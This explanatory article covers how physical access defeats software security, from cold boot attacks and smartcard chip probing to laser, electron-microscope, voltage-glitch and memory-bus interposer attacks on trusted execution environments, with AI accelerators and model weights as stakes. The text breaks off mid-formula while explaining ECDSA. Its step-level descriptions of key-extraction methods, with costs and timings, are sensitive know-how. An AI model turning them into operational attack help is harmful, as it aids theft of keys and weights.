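# Why physical access to hardware defeats software security, and how data centers protect critical chips

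## Why does software security depend on control of the machine?

Physical access means being able to touch, open, measure or replace parts of a machine, whether for a few seconds or for months. It matters because software depends on hardware to carry out its instructions. Passwords, access rules and encryption work only while the processor executes the instructions it receives and the memory returns the values the processor stored there. Someone with physical access can interfere with either, and a program running on the machine has no second machine to check against.

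The third of Microsoft's "immutable laws" of security is that if a bad guy has unrestricted physical access to your computer, "it's not your ...". The company told readers not to wait for a patch, because no software vendor could supply one. When Microsoft revised the list in *The immutable laws of security*, it softened the first law, so that running an attacker's program means the computer is no longer "solely" yours, but it kept the third law's conclusion.

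Even a mathematical proof that software is correct depends on assumptions about the hardware. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart, and its developers have a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind this, including that the hardware works correctly, has not been tampered with, and is running within its operating conditions.

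Govindavajhala and Appel (2003), in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, made such a premise fail on purpose. Their target was the Java virtual machine, which runs untrusted programs after checking that each one treats every piece of data only as the type of thing it is. Other researchers had proved these rules sound. Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a program that passed the check and then filled memory with copies of one address, laid out so that a single flipped bit in almost any copy would lead the machine to treat one type of object as another. From there the program could write anywhere in the virtual machine's memory. They opened a desktop PC and warmed its memory chips with a 50-watt lamp until, at 80 to 100 °C, isolated errors appeared. A successful attack took about a minute, and over some 15 trials the success rate came out near the 71% they had predicted. The proof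 contained no mistake. It concerned a machine that returns what it stored, and the heated PC had stopped being one. (The open case helped, and so did memory without error correction, which the two thought a fairly effective defense.)

Hardware can also fail to behave as specified when no attacker is near it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory so often that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighboring rows. SecurityWeek reported in 2025 that researchers had made this work on DDR5, the current generation of memory, and on graphics processors. Software security therefore requires keeping strangers away from the machine, but that alone is not enough.

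### Keys and roots of trust

A physical attacker is often trying to read a key, which is a secret number, commonly 128 or 256 random bits long, that an encryption method (a cipher) combines with data to make it unreadable and later to restore it. The standard ciphers, of which AES is the most common, are public, so encrypted data is secret only as long as the key is. While a processor is using a key, the key's bits must be stored in usable form, usually in main memory (DRAM, on chips separate from the processor) or in the small memories inside the processor.

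A computer can store a key in encrypted form, but the second key that decrypts it must also be stored somewhere. This chain of keys ends at a root of trust, a small piece of hardware that every other check relies on and that usually holds a secret key. In many laptops and servers, this is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which the textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* describes as basically a smartcard chip built into the motherboard.

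Secure boot starts from such a root. When the machine powers on, a program fixed in the hardware checks the digital signature on the next program before starting it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check. According to the chapter, if the machine cannot resist tampering, "an attacker can simply change the software".

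Those checks serve the owner of a machine. A customer who rents someone else's server must also worry about the operator. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature meant to keep a program and its data secret even from the operator, largely by encrypting whatever leaves the processor for main memory. Attestation lets the customer check the machine remotely. The chip signs a statement of what it is and what software it runs, and the customer sends data only if the signature is valid. This check depends on the signing key staying secret. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, points out that the party checking a statement cannot tell whether a stolen key produced it, so one physical break can undermine trust in machines the attacker never touched.

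Sources disagree on whether a trusted execution environment (TEE) should withstand physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) treats such attacks as out of scope, while Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes them as exactly the threat TEEs are meant to protect against.

In an AI data center, the AI accelerators and model weights are also worth protecting. An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a data center GPU, built to train and run AI models. Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and whoever copies them has the model without paying to train it. An attacker who alters the weights can change how the model behaves without changing any of the programs around it. An attacker might steal an accelerator for its computing power alone, or alter it because the weights pass through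 it in usable form.

*Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of attacks on memory, cites work that recovered machine-learning models from DRAM under controlled temperatures. An attacker may not need a model's weights. In *Physical Access Control Raises New Security Concerns*, a Semiconductor Engineering panel discussion, Nicole Fern of Keysight noted that someone could instead disturb a model's output or the confidence score attached to it.

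### The cold boot attack

Disk encryption shows clearly how software security depends on hardware. The software encrypts everything it writes to the disk, so a thief who removes the disk from a switched-off laptop can't read the data. But the software needs the key to read and write files, so the key stays in main memory while the disk is in use, even when the screen is locked.

*Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) describes how to recover that copy from DRAM after the power is cut. DRAM stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor, which leaks, so the computer refreshes it every few milliseconds. On six machines built between 1999 and 2007, the contents took from about 2.5 to 35 seconds to disappear completely at normal temperatures without power, whereas most security experts had assumed they vanished almost immediately. Chilling the chips to about −50 °C with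 an upturned can of compressed-air duster slowed the decay so much that typically fewer than 1% of bits were lost after ten minutes without power. One module lost 0.17% after an hour in liquid nitrogen. This left ample time to restart the machine with a small program that copied out the memory, or to move the chips to another computer and read them there.

An attacker can recover a disk encryption key even from a copy of memory that contains errors. One wrong bit spoils a key, and guessing the correct bits is slow. If a tenth of the ones in a 256-bit key have decayed to zeros, the attacker faces more than 2^56 candidates. But the disk encryption programs left extra data in memory that made guessing unnecessary. AES expands a 128-bit key, by fixed rules, into eleven "round keys" of 128 bits each, and to save time the programs computed all eleven once and kept them in memory. Halderman and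 colleagues treated these 1,408 related bits as an error-correcting code. They rebuilt keys with 15% decay in a fraction of a second, and about half of those with 30% decay within 30 seconds. They also used the rules to find the keys, by searching memory for any block that obeyed them.

"Lest We Remember: Cold Boot Attacks on Encryption Keys" describes attacks that defeated Microsoft's BitLocker, Apple's FileVault and three other disk encryption systems. The fully automated attack on BitLocker took about 25 minutes on a laptop with 2 GB of memory.

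The attack worked because DRAM still holds data after the power is off, contrary to what had been assumed. The ciphers themselves were not broken, so changing them would not have helped. TrueCrypt used a longer, 256-bit key, but the attack still found it in memory. Loop-AES used 65 keys where others used one or two, and the search found all 65. However strong the cipher, the software must keep the key available to decrypt the next file, and the attack reads it from memory.

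The TPM did not help either. It can withhold a key until the machine has booted as expected, but the key then goes into main memory like any other. BitLocker's default mode, which relied on the TPM alone, made matters worse because the machine loaded the key at boot, before the login screen. A thief could therefore switch on a laptop that had been off for days and then attack it.

The remedies that work either clear the key from memory or keep it in the processor. Switching the machine off and guarding it for a minute or so gives the memory time to lose its contents. *Security Through Amnesia* (2011) presented disk encryption that keeps its key in the processor's registers and never lets it reach DRAM. Processor makers later encrypted main memory itself, with the key on the chip. *Defending Data from SRAM-Based Attacks* observes that these processor-based designs depend on a new assumption,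 that the memory inside the processor (a type called SRAM) loses its contents almost instantly when the power is cut.

That assumption holds against cold alone. In *SRAM Has No Chill*, Mahmod and Hicks chilled a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, to its chip's rated limit and found about half the bits wrong, no better than chance. But when they powered the on-chip memory from outside while the rest of the chip restarted, they read it back with 100% accuracy on three ARM processors. This attack, too, works regardless of the cipher's strength. The processors were on small embedded boards, so the result does not automatically apply to servers.

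### What the attacker is after

An attacker may want to read secrets, change how the machine behaves, steal it, or destroy it. A defense that works against one of these can be useless or even harmful against another.

In the lamp experiment, the attacker gained control by changing the machine's behavior, without needing to learn any secret. Encryption also does not prevent theft of the accelerator itself, which still works after its data is erased. *Tamper Resistance* suggests protecting integrity and availability by running the same transactions on several servers and having them vote on the result. This method tolerates one altered or destroyed server, but it also gives a spy more copies of the data to read.

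The sharpest conflict is between keeping keys secret and keeping the module working. A module that erases its keys when its sensors detect tampering protects them from a thief, but a saboteur can disable it just by triggering the sensors. Shipping a module can also disable it. *Tamper Resistance* notes that aircraft holds can reach −40 °C, cold enough to trigger devices that self-destruct when frozen, and mentions cryptographic modules bought on eBay that arrived dead.

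### Time, tools, skill and samples

Whether a physical attack succeeds depends largely on the attacker's time with the device, tools, skill, and spare samples to practice on. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, assigns points to these resources. Evaluators award points once for devising an attack and again for repeating it on a fresh device by following instructions, with more points meaning a harder attack.

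| Resource | Easy end | Hard end | Points at the hard end (devising / repeating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | under an hour | over a month | 5 / 8 |
| Tools | up to €10,000 | several kinds, each over €200,000 | 7 / 8 |
| Skill | none in particular | experts in several fields | 7 / 6 |
| Samples | fewer than 10 | more than 100 | 3 / 6 |

ENISA also takes into account confidential knowledge of the design and access to specially unlocked samples. Spare samples matter because some attacks work only occasionally, some destroy several chips before one succeeds, and some need measurements from multiple copies of the chip.

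How long a device must resist attack depends on the secret it holds. ENISA gives the example of a card that holds only its own key, in a system that cancels the key within days of a reported loss. An attack that takes a week is then useless. If the card holds a key that the whole system shares, even a year-long attack may be worthwhile.

The cold boot attack rates near the easy end of every row. It took a team of researchers to devise, but once they had written the software, a moderately skilled person could repeat it in minutes with a can of air duster and no spare machines.

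Physical access makes attacks possible, but some are far harder than others, and they may be expensive or fail. At the low end, holders of some early payphone cards put sticky tape over one contact to stop the card from counting down its credit. According to *Tamper Resistance*, a focused ion beam workstation, which can cut and rewire a chip, rents for about a hundred dollars an hour, though buying a high-end one falls in ENISA's top price band. An attack that needed several of these machines and many months of specialists' work could plausibly cost millions of dollars. The best modules in banking and government withstand every known type of physical attack, according to the same chapter.

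Low-end attacks have been getting cheaper. Mohit Arora of the chip company Synaptics told Semiconductor Engineering's panel that an attack that used to cost $5,000 now costs $100 or $200. Reconstructing a chip's circuits is harder. Attackers can rent the equipment and buy the software, but *Tamper Resistance* says skilled reverse engineers are still in short supply.

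## What can an attacker do with a chip in a laboratory?

When a new chip fails, the chipmaker's engineers open it, photograph it, touch needles to its wires and sometimes rewire it to test a fix. An attacker who takes a security chip to a laboratory uses the same equipment, usually to extract a key. Much of what outsiders know about these attacks comes from a fight over satellite television in the 1990s.

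### The pay-TV contest

A smartcard is a computer with a processor, memory and a serial connection on one chip of at most about 25 square millimeters. Satellite broadcasters gave one to each subscriber, and the card computed the keys that unscrambled the channels the subscriber had paid for. According to *Tamper Resistance*, a 2020 textbook chapter by Ross Anderson of Cambridge University, no smartcard buyer would pay for serious security until about 1995. Until then, the industry relied on the small size of the chips, the secrecy of their design and the difficulty of getting chip-testing tools.

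Satellite television gave people a reason to attack smart cards. A satellite's signal covered all of Europe, but a broadcaster had usually bought film rights for only one or two countries and could not sell cards anywhere else. In 1993 *Star Trek*, which viewers across Europe had watched on British satellite channels for years, was encrypted, and nobody in Germany could legally buy a card to watch it. Anderson credits this with prompting many young engineering students to try to break the cards. Ireland and Canada had no laws yet against forged cards, so pirates could sell them openly there. Pay-TV cards also often shared a single secret key, so anyone who broke one card could make any number of copies.

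In *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors*, Kömmerling and Kuhn (1999) reported that since about 1994 pirates had reverse engineered almost every type of processor in European pay-TV cards, and later those in American and Asian cards, by working out each chip's design from the finished chip. The paper also describes a typical pirate's laboratory.

### Opening the chip and touching its wires

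The chip in a smartcard sits under a blob of epoxy resin. A strong acid will dissolve the resin without harming the silicon, and the chip still works afterwards with its stored data intact. In a 1996 paper also titled *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson and Markus Kuhn showed a working smartcard processor that they had exposed with $30 of supplies from a pharmacy. They thought the job needed only school chemistry.

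The attacker then maps the chip. Kömmerling and Kuhn photographed chips through an optical microscope, joined the pictures into mosaics several meters across, then stripped off the metal wiring and photographed what lay below. On the chips of the time, it was easy to find the bus, the bundle of wires between memory and processor that carries every instruction and piece of data the processor fetches. One kind of memory, whose contents the factory fixes in the structure of the chip, could be read directly from the photographs. They knew of an enthusiast who had transcribed several kilobytes of it by hand.

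To record signals on the bus, the attacker uses a probing station, a microscope with mechanical arms that can place a fine needle on a single wire. A thin glassy coating protects the wires, but a laser pulse can open a window in it no wider than the wire underneath. The bus on these cards had more than 20 lines, too many to touch at once. Kömmerling and Kuhn describe repeating the same transaction many times with two to four needles in different places, then merging the recordings. With common ciphers, a recording from one line may be enough to reconstruct the key, according to Anderson, unless the chip disguises its computation. A complete probing station cost tens of thousands of dollars in 1999, but a patient attacker could build one from second-hand parts for under $10,000.

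The industry first responded by putting several keys or algorithms in each card and using only some at a time, so that the needles would pick up only those in use. When forged cards appeared, the broadcaster sent a signal that switched genuine cards to a new set, and the forgeries stopped working until the pirates repeated the attack.

Oliver Kömmerling found a way around this. A processor reads instructions from memory in order until one of them makes it jump elsewhere. Kömmerling damaged the circuit that carries out jumps, so the processor stepped through its memory from beginning to end and put every byte on the bus, including keys that the broadcaster had not yet activated. Some cards could be read without this damage. To guard against tampering, they read through their whole memory at every start to compute a checksum, so anyone with a needle on the bus could record all of it.

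Card makers then added special encryption circuits, so that pirates would have to copy hardware as well as software. In the first version, a separate chip always computed the key for the current program and passed it to the main processor, which checked whether the customer had paid. Pirates tapped the wire between the two chips to read the key. Later versions put everything on one chip, so pirates had to reconstruct the circuit. By the late 1990s, some were paying for this work to be done by commercial laboratories whose usual business was searching rivals' chips for patent infringements.

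### Imaging with electrons

A scanning electron microscope (SEM) sweeps a beam of electrons over a surface and counts the electrons that the beam knocks loose. It shows much finer detail than an optical microscope. It can also show differences in voltage across a chip, because the voltage of each part affects how many of the loosened electrons reach the detector, and so how bright that part looks. Engineers call this voltage contrast.

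Early attackers used electron microscopes to read the voltages on the surface of a smart card's chip while it was running. The microscopes that universities could afford could not follow signals faster than a few tens of kilohertz, so the attackers slowed down the card's clock. Card makers added a circuit to detect a slow clock, but cheap card readers supplied such an erratic clock signal that the circuit often raised false alarms, and the operating system of one family of cards stopped using it. Cards eventually got their own internal clocks.

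Electron microscopes also made it practical to map whole chips. The 1996 *Tamper Resistance* paper describes a Cambridge team that etched away a chip one layer at a time, imaged each layer and used software to turn the images into a circuit diagram. Mapping Intel's 80386, the processor in many late-1980s PCs, took them two weeks. They usually needed about six copies of a chip to map it correctly.

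An attacker who wants only a key can avoid mapping most of the chip. In *Finding the AES Bits in the Haystack*, Kison, Frinken and Paar used voltage contrast to find the part of a microcontroller (a small processor with its own memory) that carried out AES encryption.

### Cutting and rewiring

In 1995 the chipmaker STM began covering its smartcard chips with a sensor wire that zigzagged across the top metal layer. If the chip detected a break in the wire when it powered up, it overwrote its keys. An attacker now had to get a needle past the wire without breaking it, or repair the wire before switching the chip on.

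A focused ion beam (FIB) can both remove material from a chip and add it. Ions are far heavier than electrons, so a strong beam of them cuts into the chip. If the operator lets in a suitable gas, the beam breaks it down and deposits metal or insulator with a precision of a few tens of nanometers. To reach a wire under the sensor layer, the operator drills a hole down to it, fills the hole with insulator, drills a narrower hole through the insulator and fills that with metal. A metal pad on top then lets an ordinary needle make electrical contact with the wire.

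In 1996 Anderson and Kuhn put the price of these machines at several million dollars, but noted that pirates on low budgets could rent time on them. In 1999 Kömmerling and Kuhn put the price of a modern one at under half a million dollars, and rental at a few hundred dollars an hour. In 2020 Anderson put rental at a hundred dollars an hour.

### Christopher Tarnovsky and the Infineon chip

At a conference in February 2010, the American engineer Christopher Tarnovsky showed how he had combined these methods to attack a family of good commercial security chips from the German company Infineon. The family included Infineon's Trusted Platform Module, the root of trust in many computers. GCN's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* describes the work.

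Tarnovsky bought chips in bulk for pennies apiece to experiment on. He stripped them layer by layer, photographed the layers with optical and electron microscopes, and stacked the pictures in Adobe Photoshop to plan a route through an intact chip. The chip encrypted its data everywhere except in the processing core, where instructions have to be unencrypted to run, so he targeted the core. He used an ion beam to bridge the circuits of the protective mesh and open holes 3 micrometers across, then put a needle on the bus. He told the audience that he could get any information stored on the chip.

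Tarnovsky's project took six months, and he estimated that a commercial laboratory would charge about $200,000 for the reverse engineering. Once he had worked out the technique, attacking another chip of the same kind took six or seven hours. These are his own figures, and Infineon had not responded when GCN published. But they fit ENISA's separate scores for devising an attack and repeating it, since nearly all of the time and money went into the first chip.

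### Light through the back of the chip

By 2007, smartcard chips typically had seven layers of metal wiring, which hid the transistors from above. The back of a chip is plain silicon, which is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength of about 1.1 micrometers or more. An attacker can therefore reach the transistors from behind with an infrared laser, but may have to grind the silicon thinner first if the chip has small features.

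Light makes a transistor conduct when it should not. Anderson and a Cambridge colleague, Sergei Skorobogatov, reported in 2002 that they had used a photographer's flashgun mounted on a microscope to cause errors in selected transistors. A laser is more precise and can flip the single bit that marks a microcontroller's memory as locked.

An attacker can also recover a key for RSA, a widely used signature method, by causing one well-timed error. An RSA public key contains a number *n*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*, and anyone who finds *p* can forge signatures. To save time, a chip often computes a signature *s* on a message *m* in two halves, one modulo *p* and one modulo *q*, and combines them. In a correct signature, *s*^*e* − *m* is a multiple of *n*, where *e* is another public number. If a laser pulse corrupts only the half modulo *q*, *s*^*e* − *m* is still a multiple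 of *p* but no longer of *q*. The greatest common divisor of *s*^*e* − *m* and *n* is then *p*, which a computer can find almost instantly. The chip can prevent this attack by checking each signature before releasing it.

A laser can read data as well as disturb it. The chip draws slightly more current when the beam strikes a transistor that is switched off, but not when it strikes one that is on. An attacker can therefore map the stored bits by scanning the beam across a memory while measuring the current.

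Transistors also give off a little infrared light when they switch. In 2009 Skorobogatov read AES keys from an Actel chip by raising its supply voltage to make this light brighter and recording it with a detector sold to amateur astronomers. Anderson had advised Actel on the chip's design in 2001, and in *Tamper Resistance* he recalls that it had countermeasures against all the attacks they knew about, but nobody had yet thought of this one. When a chip is too big to map, attackers now use this light to decide where to aim a laser or an ion beam.

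### Reading stored charge directly

Flash memory and EEPROM keep their contents without power. Each cell stores a bit by trapping electrons on an insulated piece of conductor, about 100,000 electrons in old designs and fewer than 1,000 in modern ones. Stripping a chip down shows the cells but not the charge, so designers used flash to protect against reverse engineering. Anderson's group used to think an electron microscope was too crude to read the charge, because its beam delivers billions of electrons.

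In *Reverse engineering Flash EEPROM memories using Scanning Electron Microscopy*, Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods (2016) read the memory from the back of the chip. They ground and etched away the silicon until only about 10 nanometers of oxide covered the trapped charge that stores the data, then scanned the oxide quickly with a weak electron beam. The charge changed the number of electrons reaching the detector, so ones and zeros appeared as bright and dark cells. Software could join the images and convert them to data. The researchers estimated that imaging 32 kilobytes would take about eight minutes, roughly 250 times faster than earlier methods that passed a fine tip over the cells. Preparing a chip took half a day, after they had spent days finding the right settings.

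The technique worked on a microcontroller and a smartcard chip. On a third chip, which had one transistor per memory cell instead of the others' two, the team could not easily tell ones from zeros.

Anderson puts the error rate at perhaps half a dozen wrong bits in the 256K of memory on a typical smartcard. Even if 256K means kilobits rather than kilobytes, that is only about one wrong bit in 44,000. The cold boot attack worked on copies with far more errors, so errors this rare hardly matter, and usually none of them would fall in the key. The attacker still has to work out how the chip arranges and encrypts what it stores. Skorobogatov did this for an insulin pump, on behalf of a patients' group that wanted the keys so that diabetics could adjust their own treatment.

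In August 2026 the method recovered data from a chip that no longer worked. Skorobogatov and Vertal (2026), in *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM*, describe the airbag control module of a Mercedes-Benz van after a crash. An electrical surge had blown holes in the module's processor and memory chip. Part of the silicon had evaporated, at over 3,000 °C by their estimate, and molten gold from a connecting wire had filled the cavity, a few hundred micrometers from the stored data.

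They practiced on blank chips of the same model, loading two with known data to learn which cell held which bit. They then read all 16 kilobytes from the crash chip. The chip stored six check bits with every 32 bits of data, and every check agreed, so the read-out contained no detectable error. They copied the data into a working module, and its output showed that the driver had braked for about four and a half seconds before the impact, slowing from 54 to 19 km/h.

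The chip was made with an old 130-nanometer process, and its data was unencrypted. The case still matters to anyone who disposes of hardware, because breaking a chip does not necessarily erase its data, and a chip that no longer works cannot erase its own keys.

### What would a bigger chip cost?

An attacker with a complete map of a chip's circuits can simulate the chip on a computer and rehearse attacks there. Anderson reported in 2020 that firms in China charged about 30 cents a gate to reverse engineer a chip. A gate is a basic logic element made of a few transistors. A typical smartcard has 100,000 gates, so reverse engineering one would cost about $30,000. After that, the attacker only has to read out the memory of each further card of the same type.

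An AI accelerator with some 200 billion transistors has about 50 billion gates, assuming four transistors per gate. Mapping them all at the same price per gate would cost $15 billion. That price may be too low for such a chip, since finer circuits are harder to image, but an attacker would need to map far fewer gates. An accelerator consists largely of repeated copies of the same arithmetic units and memory cells, and an analyst needs to trace each design only once. An attacker who wants only a key can ignore most of those designs too and map just the block that stores and uses it. If that block had a million gates, ten times as many as a smartcard, mapping it would cost $300,000 at that price.

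The attacker must first find the block. In *Modulation to the Rescue* (2023), Saß, Krachenfels and colleagues tried this on the Intel H610, a chip that accompanies Intel's 12th-generation processors and contains their root of trust. They calculated that testing every point on the chip once with a laser, at ten points a second, would take 111 days.

The chip takes its power through 12 separate supplies, each feeding different circuits, and the team used this to narrow the search. They mounted the chip on a custom board, varied one supply at a time, and used a heat camera or a laser to see which areas responded. This narrowed the location of the main logic to about 11% of the chip, which would cut the search from 111 days to 12, and that of the USB circuits to about 1%. The heat camera setup cost around $200,000 and the laser setup at least $1 million, though both can be rented. The team found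 the circuits but did not go on to extract a key.

An attacker may not even need the map. In *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks*, Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues (2021) loaded hundreds of random keys into chips they controlled and took a laser image through the back of the chip for each key. They then trained a neural network to predict the key from the image, without specifying where the key was or what a one or a zero looked like.

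The researchers trained networks to each predict one bit of the key from images of a programmable chip made with a 20-nanometer process, and most of the networks were correct on every test image. The researchers estimated that collecting 50 images, enough to learn one bit, would cost $509, based on a rental price of about $300 an hour for the microscope and an operator. Their estimate rose to $52,000 for a harder case, in which the key was stored among 8,192 bits of constantly changing memory.

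The test images came from the same chips as the training images, so the team only assumed that the networks would work on a victim's chip. The method also requires the attacker to load chosen keys, so it cannot recover a key that the factory burns in permanently. But if the chip uses that key to decrypt others, the decrypted keys are still exposed while they are in its memory.

### Are the newest chips out of reach?

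Most of the successes above were on old technology. Smartcards in 2019 were mostly made with processes of about 90 nanometers, while current accelerators are made with processes labeled as a few nanometers. Smaller memory cells hold fewer electrons, and Courbon and colleagues found that on their chip with smaller features, they could make fewer passes with the beam before all the cells looked alike. Skorobogatov and Vertal also expect chips made with smaller processes to be harder to attack.

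A chip's complexity also makes attacks harder. Shepherd, Markantonakis and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices*, reviewed more than 50 papers and concluded that modern phone chips had frustrated traditional attacks. These chips have several cores running at over a billion cycles a second, which makes it hard to time a fault precisely or pick out one signal from the rest.

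The many layers of metal are a weaker defense, because an attacker can come in from the back. This is easier with fast modern chips, which usually sit face down in their packages with the bare back on top. The 20-nanometer chip that Krachenfels and colleagues attacked needed no preparation.

Small features are harder to read with a laser, but the process label is a poor guide to how much harder. The team's laser spot was about 1 micrometer wide, and special lenses can improve the resolution to about 0.2 micrometers. On the 20-nanometer chip, each cell of the key memory measured about 2.8 by 3.1 micrometers. These cells were larger than the memory cells on the team's 180-nanometer chip, probably because the designers wanted to limit leaking current. A laser can read a key stored in cells that large, however small the transistors elsewhere on the chip are. The team left open whether a laser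 can read cells smaller than its spot.

Some engineers think newer chips are more exposed. In Semiconductor Engineering's *New Security Risks Create Need For Stealthy Chips*, Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys says very thin chips give off enough light for an observer to work out what is in memory by averaging many samples. Synopsys sells security designs, so Borza stands to gain from concern about the threat, but Skorobogatov's work on the Actel chip shows that the effect is real. Attackers' tools also improve along with chips, because manufacturers need the same kinds of tools to examine their own latest products.

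Destroying samples costs far more with accelerators than it did with Tarnovsky's chips, which were pennies apiece. If an accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, half a dozen cost a few hundred thousand, which would stop a student but not a government. An attacker can also practice on chips bought on the open market and risk the stolen one only at the end.

Destroying the last chip does not always matter to an attacker, because a stolen copy of a key that signs attestation statements works without the chip. Anderson thinks destructive methods are of limited interest when every device has its own key, but that is less true for attestation keys.

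None of these teams took a key from an AI accelerator. The closest examples are the 20-nanometer programmable chip and the circuit search on Intel's H610, so we can only infer that the same methods would work on a current accelerator. That inference is reasonable for an attacker with several samples, millions of dollars and months to spend. Published work is also a poor guide to what such attackers can already do, since a company or intelligence agency that had succeeded would have good reason to keep it secret. But any of them would need to remove the chip from its server and work on it unobserved in a laboratory for hours or weeks. Anderson and Kuhn's 1996 paper *Tamper Resistance* called unsupervised access the "critical question".

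## How can server processors be attacked without opening the chip?

A working processor draws current from a power supply and exchanges data with memory over wires on the circuit board. An attacker can measure or disturb the current or the data without opening the chip. These attacks need no microscope, and some take only a few minutes at the server and a couple of hundred dollars' worth of parts.

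### Measuring and disturbing the power supply

A transistor draws a little extra current when it switches, so the current flowing into a chip depends slightly on the data inside. Power analysis uses this as a side channel, a physical effect that leaks information. The attacker records the current while the chip encrypts many known blocks of data, then guesses one byte of the key and predicts which encryptions should have drawn more current. With enough recordings, only the right guess gives predictions that match. A byte has 256 possible values, so the 16 bytes of an AES-128 key take at most 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128.

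Luo, Fei and colleagues used power analysis to attack a graphics processor in *Side-Channel Power Analysis of a GPU AES Implementation* (2015). They recovered every byte of the last AES round key, which gives the original key because the rules that expand a key also run backward. However, the key belonged to an AES program running on the GPU and was not built into the chip. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Mishra and colleagues on remote power attacks against Intel's trusted execution environments (TEEs).

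Voltage glitching is a form of fault injection, like the laser pulses that corrupt a signature. The attacker drops the supply voltage for an instant, long enough to corrupt one step of a computation but too short to crash the chip. If the attacker does this while secure boot is checking the signature on the next program, the check can accept an invalid signature, and the processor then runs the attacker's program.

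In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Jacob and colleagues used such a glitch against AMD's server processors. Each contains a small security processor that is the root of trust for SEV, AMD's TEE for virtual machines. (Virtual machines are simulated computers, many of which run on one server, and they are what cloud customers usually rent.) The team ran their own code on the security processor in all three generations that then supported SEV, and extracted keys that let them fake attestation reports. They could then attack a customer's virtual machine on a server they had never touched. No update can fix the faulty check, because it is in a program fixed in the silicon.

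A glitch has to hit a very short time window, which takes many attempts to find. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a paper on AMD's attestation keys, attacks on memory generally require less of the attacker than fault injection does.

### Tapping the memory bus

The memory bus connects a server's processor to its main memory, which sits on removable modules. An interposer is a device placed between two components to read or alter the signals passing between them. On a memory bus, it is a small circuit board that plugs into the memory slot, and the module plugs into the board.

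Intel's SGX protects a single program, called an enclave, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP (the current version of SEV) protect whole virtual machines. All three TEEs encrypt main memory, so an interposer should capture only ciphertext, the scrambled form of the data.

In 2020, however, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that the bus also carried unencrypted addresses. An observer could follow which parts of memory a program used, and in what order, without decrypting anything. The equipment was expensive, and companies that relied on TEEs often argued that such attacks were practical only for well-funded laboratories. Three projects in autumn 2025 undermined that argument, and all three exploited a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory.

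### Why the same data always looks the same

Intel's server processors encrypt memory with a method called AES-XTS:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the plaintext, C is the ciphertext, and E is AES encryption with a secret key. The ⊕ operation compares two bit strings and gives a 1 wherever they differ. T, the "tweak", is a number that depends on the memory address, so equal values at different addresses produce different ciphertexts. T does not change over time, so if a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the bus twice. Cryptographers call such encryption deterministic.

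Suppose a program stores a secret answer as four bits, 0110 for yes and 0000 for no. A made-up cipher E turns 0011 into 1000 and 0101 into 0001.

| Address | Plaintext P | Tweak T | P ⊕ T | E(P ⊕ T) | Ciphertext C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0110 (yes) | 0101 | 0011 | 1000 | 1101 |
| A | 0000 (no) | 0101 | 0101 | 0001 | 0100 |
| B | 0110 (yes) | 0011 | 0101 | 0001 | 0010 |

An observer without the key cannot decrypt 1101. But an observer who knows that 1101 stood for yes once at address A can recognize yes whenever 1101 appears there again. The observer can collect such matches in a dictionary. Real AES blocks are 128 bits long, so nobody could list every possible value, but a dictionary is practical whenever a program chooses among a few values that the attacker can predict or provoke.

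A second weakness of deterministic encryption is that an attacker can put an old ciphertext back at its original address and it will decrypt without error, because the formula doesn't take into account when the processor wrote it.

### Battering RAM and WireTap

*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) exploited the second weakness. For about $10 and with one-time access to a memory module, the researchers made the module report a false size to the processor, so that two different addresses led to the same place in memory. The processor protected one address but not the other, its alias. An attacker could use the alias to copy ciphertext out and later put it back, and the researchers broke SEV-SNP's attestation this way. Intel and AMD responded with firmware that checks for aliases when the machine starts.

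Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, got past those checks. Its interposer, built for the older DDR4 memory, behaves normally while the machine starts and alters the address signals only later. KU Leuven says the parts cost less than 50 euros, and its researcher Jo Van Bulck said the attack needs limited physical access to the motherboard. The attack worked on both Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) acknowledged in customer guidance that it gave arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory. An attacker with that access can take any secret an enclave keeps in memory.

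WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also used DDR4 but only observed memory traffic. The team built the interposer from second-hand electronics that were too slow for a normal server, so they slowed the bus to 1,333 million transfers a second, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). The same article puts the cost of the two projects' interposers between $50 and $1,000. The WireTap team controlled an SGX enclave's timing, built a dictionary of its ciphertexts and extracted the machine's attestation key in under 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

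Intel said both attacks were specific to its third-generation Xeon server processors with DDR4 memory, but this reassured owners of newer servers for only a few weeks.

### From one leaked number to a private key

A dictionary cannot contain every possible 256-bit attestation key, but an attacker can still use a dictionary to find the key because of how the chip signs.

The signature method is ECDSA. Its private key is a number d. To sign a message, the chip reduces the message to a number h and picks a fresh random number k, called a nonce. It derives a number r from k, then computes

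s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

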